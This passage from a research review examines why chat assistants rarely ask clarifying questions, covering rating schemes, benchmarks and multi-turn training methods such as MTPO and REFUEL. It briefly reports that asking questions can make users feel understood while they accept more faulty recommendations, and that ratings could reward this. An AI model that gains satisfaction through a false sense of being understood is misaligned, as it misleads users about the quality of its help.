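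The labels overstate the value of asking because the program gives each listed answer one simulated user, which treats all readings as equally likely. If 95% of people who ask about football mean soccer, an immediate answer about soccer serves 95% of them, but the program counts it as serving half. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) suggests that cases where one meaning dominates are common in web search. In one of its two data sets, clarifying questions were less useful for queries with several distinct meanings than for merely broad ones, probably because one meaning tends to dominate.

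The experiment supports the central claim about labels, because the same candidate questions led to better models when the labels reflected what happened next. It doesn't directly test the claim about human raters, because no person rated a question under either scheme. The answers were also only a few words long and easy to check against a list of correct ones, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a letter to a landlord. GPT-4 played the user in the tests, and the models were small even by 2024 standards.

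### Effort, and a false sense of being understood

Questions can annoy people, which the calculation accounts for with a penalty for asking. The landlord question is worth asking as long as this penalty is no more than 0.35, about a third of the value of the right letter. A bigger problem is that some users may leave instead of answering. If they get nothing, the question stops being worthwhile once about 26% of users leave. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users always answered truthfully and never left.

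Counting the words in a reply measures only part of the burden on the user. In the film experiment, clarifying replies were the shortest on average, and direct answers to very vague requests were the longest. A question may therefore be quicker to read than the answer it replaces, but the user also has to reply to it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations as success minus penalties for the assistant's words and for unhelpful questions. It subtracts nothing for the user's words, so it also leaves out part of the burden.

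Asking better questions can reduce the burden on users. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about software tasks, rewarding questions that affect the result and that users can realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance while asking 41% fewer questions.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that asking users questions can have a drawback they don't notice. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and for half of them the assistant asked two questions before recommending anything. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also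 accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% against 61%), perhaps partly because those responses now fitted their preferences. More worryingly, among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Because the experiment fixed the number of errors, it could not show how many errors good questions would have prevented.

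These findings complicate the proposal to collect ratings after the next turn. Satisfaction rose even though the responses contained as many errors as before, so later ratings could reward questions for making people feel understood. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by checking each reply against a known answer, which is impossible for much of what people ask a chatbot.

### Covering both readings in one reply

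The assistant could also write two clearly labeled letters, one asking for repairs and one ending the lease. The user then picks one without having to answer a question. If reading the extra letter lowers the reply's value by 0.05 and the right letter is acceptable 95% of the time, the reply is worth 0.90, slightly more than asking.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For ambiguous requests, the reward is the share of valid answers that the reply covers, and for clear ones it falls with each unnecessary alternative. On a test of conversational question answering, the model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the expected ones, against 75.1 for ACT, a method that trains models to ask clarifying questions. ACT was a strong baseline, since *Let Me Clarify*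 (2026) notes that it had outperformed DPO on several conversational tasks. But the two systems used different base models, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

Like asking a question, listing interpretations can be unnecessary. On clear questions, only about 41% of the answers that Saparina and Lapata's model gave matched the expected answer, and most of the rest were unneeded alternatives. They suggest that clarifying questions may work better for requests with many readings. Questions may also work better for requests that depend on facts only the user has. For example, a model can write two letters to a landlord for two different purposes, but it can't include what is broken or when the lease began unless the user tells it.

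Whether listing several answers looks better than asking a question also depends on how researchers score replies. Herlihy and colleagues averaged scores over every film in a reply, so a list that covered several tastes lost points for the films that didn't match the user's. Saparina and Lapata rewarded replies that covered the possible meanings of an ambiguous request, which favours lists. Raters who judge single replies can see the benefit of a list at once, but the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. Their ratings may therefore favour a reply with two letters even where one short question would have been easier for the user.

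### Instructing raters, and paying for questions

If raters undervalue questions, developers could tell them not to. Sparrow's rule about asking when the user is unclear was an instruction of this kind. Guidelines can also discourage questions. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human ratings, were told to penalise answers that are too short and lack important information. A strict rater could apply that to a reply that consists only of a question.

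Broad instructions to raters have limits, even when they are sound. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters interpret words such as "helpful" differently and judge by superficial features when they are short of time. It recommends stating which qualities take priority. An instruction such as "prefer a question if a wrong guess would waste the user's time" would probably help in obvious cases. In closer cases, the rater still has to estimate how likely each interpretation of the request is and how well the assistant would use the user's answer. When Shani and colleagues told a language-model judge of single replies to consider the whole conversation, the model trained on its judgments still lost to one trained on whole conversations.

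Another option is to add a fixed bonus for asking. In the landlord example, a bonus of 0.95 raises the question's immediate score from −0.1 to 0.85, which is its true worth. But the question about how long the user has lived in the flat would also score 0.85 and beat the letter's 0.6, although asking it and then answering is worth only 0.5. A fixed bonus rewards every question equally, however useful it is. To reward usefulness, the bonus would have to equal the expected value of what follows, which is what a value function estimates. Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, which learned to put several questions in one reply, shows what can happen when a reward model scores questions too highly.

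Newer reward schemes are designed to reward only relevant questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the training program removes information from a request and keeps a list of what is missing. A question scores 0.8 if it targets at least one missing item, 1.0 if it covers them all, and −0.8 if it targets none. Answering before the last turn scores −2.0. This suits requests that are known to lack information, but the penalty for answering early would be harmful on a request that was clear from the start.

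*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tests a model on both ambiguous and clear requests. It combines a reward for the final answer with a bonus for the decision to ask and a measure of how much the user's reply helped. Without the bonus and the measure of helpfulness, the model asked for clarification on only 8.7% of ambiguous requests and 3.5% of clear ones. Rewarding the final answer was apparently not enough to make it ask, possibly because a model that seldom asks has few chances to learn that asking helps. Removing only the bonus made questions rarer and worse. The model more often answered its own question or restated the request without asking anything.

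Outcome rewards can work in simpler settings. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, where the reward includes a penalty for each question, a method called BACE reached a reward of 0.940. In more than 99% of its decisions, it asked a question when several candidates remained possible and answered when only one did. ArCHer, another method trained on the same task, asked the right number of questions in only 34% of the conversations that needed three. Both methods had a finite list of candidates to narrow down, but an open-ended request such as the landlord letter has no such list.

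## How well current assistants ask, and how much ratings explain

Recent chat assistants rarely ask for missing information, and they use information poorly when they receive it in pieces. Ratings of single replies could directly explain why they rarely ask, but experiments support this explanation only partly.

### How often assistants ask

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. For their test, VagueBench, they took 250 complete requests and removed information in two steps. One request was for a summary of an article in five bullet points, focused on its economic implications. The first step removed the goal of summarizing, leaving a request to "work on" the article in five bullet points with that focus. The second removed the details too, leaving only "Help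 me work on this article". In the test, a language model plays the user and reveals a missing item only when the assistant asks about it.

| Model | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when goal and details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | not reported |
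| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on conversations with good questions | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The first three models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have all since released newer ones. Qwen is an open model that the researchers could retrain.

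VagueBench counts every direct answer to an incomplete request as a mistake, which is too strict. Someone who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, and an assistant that guesses so saves the user a turn. The quality of the final answers shows how much the missing questions mattered. Zhang, Bao and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, deducting points for omissions and unsupported assumptions. When only the goal was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom asked but scored 0.60, close to the 0.64 of the Qwen model that asked 88% of the time. When the details were missing too, the gap widened, with Claude at 0.52 and the Qwen model at 0.67.

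Even these gaps overstate how much asking helped. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen's score on complete requests, where there was nothing to ask, from 0.58 to 0.74. Its score on requests with a missing goal rose by about as much (0.49 to 0.64), so better answering could explain that whole gain. The improvement was clearly larger only on the vaguest requests, from 0.38 to 0.67.

Results also depend on what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, counts any explicit request for information or permission that the task needs, even if the agent carries on without waiting. It excludes optional follow-up offers and questions in the agent's private reasoning. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a topic and write a long report, has a separate category for replies that state an assumption and then proceed. A landlord letter that opens with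 "I've assumed you want repairs" would fit this category. The user can correct the stated assumption, but a test that sorts replies only into questions and answers counts it the same as a silent guess.

### Knowing when to ask

Qwen asked questions far more often when instructed to, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that training had suppressed an ability the model already had. But the instructed model asked questions in response to 42.8% of complete requests, compared with 38.4% of requests with the goal missing, so it could evidently write questions but was poor at identifying which requests needed them.

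Missing information can be hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which can be read in several ways, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but leave out facts needed to solve it. A question about the highest-paid football player is ambiguous, and a model that knows two sports are called football can spot the problem in the word itself. A request for a letter about repairs can be clear but leave out what is broken. Nothing in its wording points to the missing detail, so a model can invent one, such as a leaking tap, and still write a fluent letter.

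Training can teach a model to ask questions selectively. Zhang, Bao and colleagues used a strong model to propose questions at each stage of a conversation, then rewarded each question for the missing items it uncovered and for the quality of the final answers it could lead to. When they removed the reward for final answers, the model uncovered almost as many items per question, but its final answers scored 0.06 to 0.07 points lower, apparently because it had learned to collect less important information. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent that, in a different test, asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time.

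This behavior transfers less well to unfamiliar material. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model with the same training reached 34.4%, and GPT-5.4, without it, asked 5.1% of the time.

### Assistants and people in the same conversation

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares how models and people use *grounding acts*, the moves by which speakers make sure they understand each other. It counts clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more about something already understood, and acknowledgements such as "I see". In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher checks whether she means a head girl. Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

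The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English teaching and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the conversation so far, and GPT-4 classified the grounding acts. On average, GPT-3.5's replies were 77.5% less likely than the human replies to contain a grounding act.

The gap varied by setting. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their turns, against 10.8% for GPT-3.5. In the English lessons, teachers and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions at almost the same rate (12.0% and 11.6%), but teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. People also rarely ask clarifying questions, because most turns don't need them. Their rate is therefore not a target for how often an assistant should ask when a request is incomplete.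 A counsellor's habits may also not suit someone who wants help writing a letter.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether models and people used these acts at the same moments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people responding to the same emotional-support conversations reached about 0.38 on average. GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 0.12 for follow-up questions and zero for clarifying questions, which it never asked in those conversations. When instructed to ask more, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate, and the timing of its few clarifying questions matched people's no better than chance. An instruction later made Qwen ask indiscriminately too.

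### Failures after the information arrives

An assistant can also fail when the user volunteers all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The user reveals the next piece whether or not the assistant asks for it, so a low final score does not mean the assistant lacked the facts.

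The experiment covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models given the same pieces in a single message reached 95% of their original scores, so splitting and rewording the instructions had lost little information. The main change was that the models became less consistent. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same problem more than doubled.

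Answering too early is a likely reason. In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the first full attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may also be harder to solve in pieces. Better evidence that earlier turns lower scores comes from conversations in which the user ended by repeating every piece of information in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the repetition, but still below the 90.9 it reached when that information opened the conversation. The final message contained everything it needed, so it was apparently still building on its earlier attempts.

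The damage also makes clarifying questions less useful, because the user's answer always arrives in a later message. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi found the same unreliability with instructions split into just two pieces. An assistant could ask the landlord question, learn that the user wants to end the lease, and still include parts of the repairs letter it had begun to assume the user wanted.

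*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) gave each model the same self-contained question twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation on a related topic, so that missing information could not explain a difference between the replies. A language model then compared the two replies. If the setting made no difference, the reply in conversation would win half the time. It won 47.6% of comparisons for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. The score does not correct for length, so some replies in conversation may have lost because they were shorter and did not repeat what an earlier turn had covered.

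Assistants also struggle to remember details over long conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* by Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) is a Chinese-language test with 209 tasks of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and dozens of turns later wants flowers for the home, so the assistant must avoid lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In others, it has to apply a price that the user has revised several times or work out what "it" refers to. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 model configurations tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. Ye and colleagues selected the tasks partly for difficulty, so assistants should do better in ordinary conversations. The answer to each task can always be worked out from the conversation, so a low score indicates poor tracking of what the user said. The test doesn't measure whether the assistant asks enough questions.

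### What preference training changes

If ratings explain how little assistants ask, a model should ask less after preference training than before it. Shaikh and colleagues tested this with Llama models of 7 billion parameters, trained on three collections of human feedback. The rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO and 12.1% after DPO. These falls seem to be relative, in which case they are much smaller than the 77.5% gap between GPT-3.5 and people. Agreement with people about when to use the acts fell much further, by 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO.

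In another experiment, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on example conversations and then applied DPO, saving ten versions along the way. As DPO went on, the model's agreement with people declined for all three grounding acts. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of replies to 16.0%, but clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Preference training seems to have made the model worse at judging when to ask, but there is no sign that it made clarifying questions rarer.

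The DPO data favoured replies without questions. In UltraFeedback, the collection used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. But those preferences are synthetic, so they are not evidence of what human raters like. The count also included all questions, from requests for missing facts to polite offers of more help.

Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of emotional-support turns, close to the human rate. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8% of turns and GPT-4 in 12.3%. The newer procedure may have made the models ask less often, but OpenAI has not published enough about it to separate the effect of ratings from that of other changes.

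The researchers who blame ratings are either cautious or rely on inference. Zhang and colleagues, who compared labels given before and after the user's next turn, introduce the explanation with "We speculate". Their main results are about the quality of questions, not how often models ask them. Zhang, Bao and colleagues state more firmly that post-training penalises pausing to ask, but they did not test any model before and after ordinary preference training.

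A direct test would start with one model and one set of candidate replies, some asking clarifying questions and others answering. Human raters would compare some pairs of replies immediately and others after the next exchange. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on each set of ratings. If the copy trained on immediate ratings asked fewer questions when requests were incomplete, and both copies asked equally few when requests were complete, the timing of the ratings would be the cause of the difference.

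### Examples, conversation data and product choices

Assistants may rarely ask questions simply because the replies they learned to imitate rarely contain any. In UltraChat, the collection of example conversations on which Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, only 11.8% of samples contained a question from the assistant. When Qwen was fine-tuned on conversations with good questions, the share of requests with a missing goal on which it asked rose from 1.6% to 82.0%, and reinforcement learning added only 6.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence that examples can determine how often an assistant asks, but it does not prove that a lack of such examples caused the original low rate. Ordinary preference training might also lower the rate again, which Zhang, Bao and colleagues did not test.

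Scarce conversation data better explains weak replies late in a conversation. Graf and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B model whose replies in conversation won 30.1% of comparisons against its own single-turn replies. Preference training on single-turn data alone raised this to 35.0%, so such training did not cause the gap. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data raised it to 41.2%, and a mixture of 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. Scores for following instructions and general knowledge barely changed. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations instead worked about as well (42.9%) but lowered both scores by about five points. These results don't measure how well the models ask clarifying questions, because the final question in each conversation was already complete.

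Long contexts are probably not the main cause of either problem. In VagueBench, assistants failed to ask in their first reply, when the conversation was one short message. Graf and colleagues kept their conversations to about 4,700 tokens, and Laban and Hayashi found problems after two turns. Length matters more for remembering a detail such as a cat across 40 turns, and it could affect training indirectly if reward models judge long conversations badly.

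Instructions from the company that runs an assistant can change how often it asks, as the prompted Qwen model shows, so a product may behave differently from the same model in a laboratory test. But these instructions don't fully explain why assistants seldom ask. Laban and Hayashi gave their models only the minimum instructions needed for each task, with no advice on how to converse, and in four of the six tasks the models usually attempted an answer at the first turn. A company that wants its product to always produce something at once can also train for this by choosing example replies, rating guidelines and rewards to match. The resulting model would seldom ask, even if every rater had judged the value of a question correctly.

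## Learning from one score for a long conversation

A rating of a whole conversation can credit a reply for its later effects, but each conversation then yields only one rating. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off for agents that DeepMind trained to follow people's instructions in a simulated 3D house. Raters watched recordings of five-minute sessions and marked moments of progress, such as picking up the right object, and moments of failure, such as dropping it. They left about 14 marks per session. A reward model learned from the marks to estimate how well a session was going, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in that estimate. In live tests the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was over 90% of the success rate of people in the same role.

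Each test session contained about 3.5 instructions, so the average task took under a minute and a half. Abramson and colleagues warn that the method, like the dialogue methods behind Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant, may work poorly for goals that take longer to reach. People tend to judge what has just happened because that is easier. The agent may then avoid an action that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. The obvious remedy is to judge long interactions as a whole, but Abramson and colleagues point out that this could make feedback scarce.

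### Which reply deserves the credit

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a dispute with a landlord, gets 20 replies, and rates the whole conversation 4 out of 5. Early on, the assistant asked when the lease began, and the answer later kept it from giving the wrong notice period. In another reply, it misstated a filing deadline. The rating doesn't separate the effects of these two replies. Working out how much each reply contributed to the rating is called *credit assignment*.

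The simplest approach gives every reply the same credit, as GRPO does when it applies one advantage to a whole conversation. If the conversation scored above average, the update makes both the useful question and the misstated deadline more likely. These errors should average out over many conversations, because useful questions appear more often in high-scoring conversations and wrong deadlines in low-scoring ones.

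Suppose that one reply raises the final score by $d$ on average compared with an alternative, and that each of $k$ replies adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ conversations for each option, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2k/n}$. The true difference equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{8k}{d^2}$$

With 20 noisy replies and an effect of 0.2, this gives 4,000 conversations per option. If raters could score the reply by itself, $k$ would be 1 and each option would need only 200 ratings. At these sample sizes, a real effect of 0.2 would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Reaching that threshold 80% of the time would take about twice as much data.

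*Branching* reduces the number of pairs needed. The program generates the first 14 replies once, then finishes the conversation twice, once with each option for the 15th reply. Because both versions share the first 14 replies, the noise from those replies cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. Only the last six replies add noise, so 1,200 pairs are enough, and the assistant writes about 31,000 replies in total instead of 160,000. Branching at the second reply would save very little, because 19 noisy replies would remain.

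These figures assume that effects add up and that the noise in one reply is independent of the noise in the others. The second assumption is unlikely to hold in real conversations, because a user annoyed by the third reply may react badly to the next ten. If every pair of replies had a correlation of just 0.1, the comparison without branching would need 11,600 conversations per option. A user who corrects the assistant's early mistakes would have the opposite effect, because later replies would make up for earlier ones.

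In this calculation, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of noisy replies and quadruples when the effect is halved. These proportions are more useful than the absolute amount of data, which does not predict what a training run needs. Each conversation provides some evidence about all 20 replies, and a network can apply what it learns about one question to similar questions.

A reward model can do much of the rating for whole conversations, as it can for single replies. It scores conversations that the program generates with a simulated user. People still have to rate enough conversations to train the reward model, and the usefulness of the generated conversations depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

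### Conversations that nobody rates

Developers could ask the assistant's own users for ratings, but users don't have to give them. If one user in 100 did, developers would need 400,000 conversations per option to collect 4,000 rated ones. A popular product might have that many, but it would be harder to correct for differences between the people who leave ratings and those who don't.

Suppose an assistant opens with a question. Of its users, 70% stay to the end and rate the conversation 4.5 out of 5 on average. The other 30% give up without rating it but would have given it 1, so the average over all users would be 3.45. Another assistant answers at once, and all its users stay and give an average rating of 4.0. The first assistant gets the higher average from the collected ratings, although users are worse off with it on average. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the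 wrong conclusion look more certain. The bias would run the other way if annoyed users were the most likely to rate the conversation.

Developers can avoid this problem by paying people to rate every conversation in a sample. But a paid rater has to read all 20 replies to make one judgement, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers made one at each of the assistant's turns.

### Comparing two finished conversations

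Whole conversations can also be hard to compare. Abramson and colleagues compared moments within one session rather than asking raters to compare two sessions, because open-ended sessions differed too much and even those with the same starting point could soon diverge.

Shani and colleagues compare whole conversations that begin from the same prompt. In their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the policy holds two conversations, and a preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first. The model does not score either conversation alone. MTPO therefore does not need the Bradley–Terry formula, which cannot represent circular preferences, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

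Without scores, there is no ordinary return to assign to a reply. In reinforcement learning, a *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain situation and then following the policy. Shani and colleagues define a version for preferences:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{\text{end}}\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[x_{h'}]\;\Big|\;x_h,y_h\Big]$$

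Here $x_h$ is the conversation so far, $y_h$ is the next reply, and $x_{\text{end}}$ is the finished conversation if the policy $\pi$ continues from there. The first term is the probability that the finished conversation beats one produced by a rival policy $\pi'$. The second is the KL penalty over the remaining replies, with strength $\alpha$.

MTPO compares conversations generated by the current policy with others from the same policy. Suppose the policy opens with a letter to the landlord 90% of the time and a clarifying question 10% of the time, and that conversations opening with the question beat those opening with the letter 70% of the time. Ignoring the penalty, the question has a Q-value of 0.68 and the letter 0.48. Their weighted average is 0.5 because both sides of the comparison come from the same policy. The update makes the question more likely because its Q-value is above this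 average, even if the question looked unhelpful at the time.

The rival always starts from the first message, even when the Q-function evaluates a reply in the middle of a conversation. The reply therefore has to lead to a better conversation than ones that differed from the beginning. If a conversation has already gone badly, every possible reply may have a low Q-value. A value function estimates the expected outcome from that point, so a reply that partly rescues the conversation can still have a positive advantage.

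In theory, repeated updates lead to a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the KL penalty. The proof covers an idealised version with exact Q-values. The version for language models estimates these values with a trained value function and omits one stabilising term.

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on the simulated teaching task that they also used to compare single-reply and conversation-level training. Each student preferred a way of learning, such as lectures, discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher did not know which. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the better of two MTPO variants beat single-reply RLHF in 72% of comparisons for models with 770 million parameters and in over 90% for models with 3 billion. It also beat RLHF with a reward model for whole conversations, in 71% and 86% of comparisons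 respectively. In a separate set of comparisons with a smaller judge, it won 65% against single-reply RLHF and 59% against the whole-conversation version.

Gemini Ultra had also labelled the training preferences, and Shani and colleagues state that the goal was to match its preferences, not those of human raters. Its instructions were to consider clear presentation, enthusiasm and student participation, and to look beyond whether the student had understood. The results therefore show that MTPO improved performance on the judge's criteria, but not that students learned more.

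In the second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, a goal that a program could measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which received the price itself, reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO received only comparisons between finished conversations and reached 57.1. When trained on a fixed set of preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. Comparisons can therefore be almost as useful as exact scores, at least when a program can supply as many as training requires. The experiment did not test how well MTPO works with few comparisons.

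### Two continuations from one history

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses branching to avoid training a value function, which can be unstable and take a lot of memory. In its method, REFUEL, the policy first completes a conversation with a simulated user. The program then goes back to just before one of the policy's replies, chosen at random. The policy writes a different reply there and continues to the end, and a reward model scores both finished conversations.

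The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' Q-values. This is because a reply's Q-value is the average final score over all the ways the conversation might continue after it, with the policy writing the later replies, and each simulated continuation is one random draw from those possibilities. A single difference can be far off if one simulated user happened to be difficult, but the errors average out over many pairs. The average is correct only for the current policy, the given reward model and the simulated user. Training changes the policy, so the program generates new pairs after each round.

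REFUEL uses these differences as targets for the policy. Write $y$ and $y'$ for the two replies, $s$ for the shared history, and $r$ and $r'$ for the final scores. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula comes from the same rearrangement that DPO uses, in which the awkward sum $Z$ cancels between two replies to the same history. The target is different, however. DPO fits a rater's choice between two replies, whereas REFUEL fits a difference in final scores.

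Suppose a landlord conversation scores 1.5 when it continues from a question and 1.0 when it continues from a letter. With $\eta = 1$, the loss for this pair is zero when the odds of the question against the letter have risen by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A policy that had written six letters for every question would then write about 3.6. If a second pair from the same history differed by −0.3, the best fit would be to the average difference, 0.1, and the odds would rise by only 11%.

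### Histories written by another model

Single-reply methods often train on conversations from an existing data set. The policy receives the history and writes only the final reply, so it learns to continue conversations that another model or a person began. In use, the history contains the policy's own earlier replies, which is a form of distribution shift. Those replies may contain mistakes, such as not asking for the lease date or misinterpreting the user's first message, and the training conversations may include few examples of how to recover from them.

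Gao and colleagues tested the effect of this problem separately from that of the horizon's length. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in four ways with the same update rule. The conversation histories came either from the data set or from the policy's own conversations with a simulated user. For each source, they trained the model either on the last reply only or on a reply at any point in the conversation, which they judged by the final score. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original over 500 conversations with five assistant replies each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

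| Histories in training | Replies trained | 1st reply | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the data set | Last only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| The policy's own | Last only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| From the data set | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The policy's own (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
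| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Using the policy's own histories added 2.7 points to the average, as did training replies at any point in the conversation. Doing both added 5.1. The policy's own histories seem to matter about as much as a longer horizon. REFUEL did worse than the simplest method on the first reply and better on the last three, as one would expect if it gave up some immediate quality for a better conversation later.

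The differences are small, however. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their model beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in longer conversations, but its lead was only 4.2 points on the fourth reply and 3.2 on the fifth. The larger model was well ahead on the first two replies and had the higher average win rate.

In another test, the user's messages came from existing conversations and did not depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL still did best, with a win rate of 79.6% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning conversations, against 73.4% for training on the last reply with the policy's own histories. A user who follows a script can't answer a clarifying question, so the gain must have come from something other than clarifying questions, such as better use of the policy's own earlier replies. Training on replies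 at any point in the conversation, but with histories from the data set, had a win rate of only 34.4%, so a longer horizon can evidently make a model worse when the histories are not its own.

Gao and colleagues suggest that mismatched histories help explain why language models struggle to ask for missing information, but they didn't test this by counting the questions their models asked. Their theoretical guarantee is only that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy whose histories and replies already occur often enough in training, so it doesn't cover questions that the policy being trained rarely asks.

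### Rewards after every reply

Some methods add a reward after each reply instead of waiting for the final score. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotional support. A judging model tracks three needs of a simulated user: to have their situation understood, to have their feelings recognised, and to get active support. The user's state is a point in three dimensions, with all needs satisfied at the origin. The reward for a reply is how much it reduces the distance to the origin. For example, moving a user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) reduces the distance from 5 to 3, so the reward is 2.

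Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so a reply that temporarily upsets the user doesn't lower the total if the user recovers. MICA combines the total from each reply onwards with the immediate reward, putting the two on comparable scales and weighting them equally. It mildly discounts later rewards in the total, so progress ten exchanges later counts for about 60% of its value.

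Suppose a difficult question moves the user 1 unit away from the origin, and the next exchange brings the user 3 units closer. The question's immediate reward is −1, but its discounted total is 1.85. If other replies average zero on both measures, the half of MICA's advantage based on immediate reward discourages the question, while the half based on the discounted total encourages it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared these choices on a 30-case test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges the conversation. The GRPO baseline used the same rewards but summed them into one score for the whole conversation.

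| Base model | Before training | One summed score (GRPO) | Immediate rewards only | Totals from each reply onwards | Both (MICA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 38.5 | 36.1 | 41.5 |

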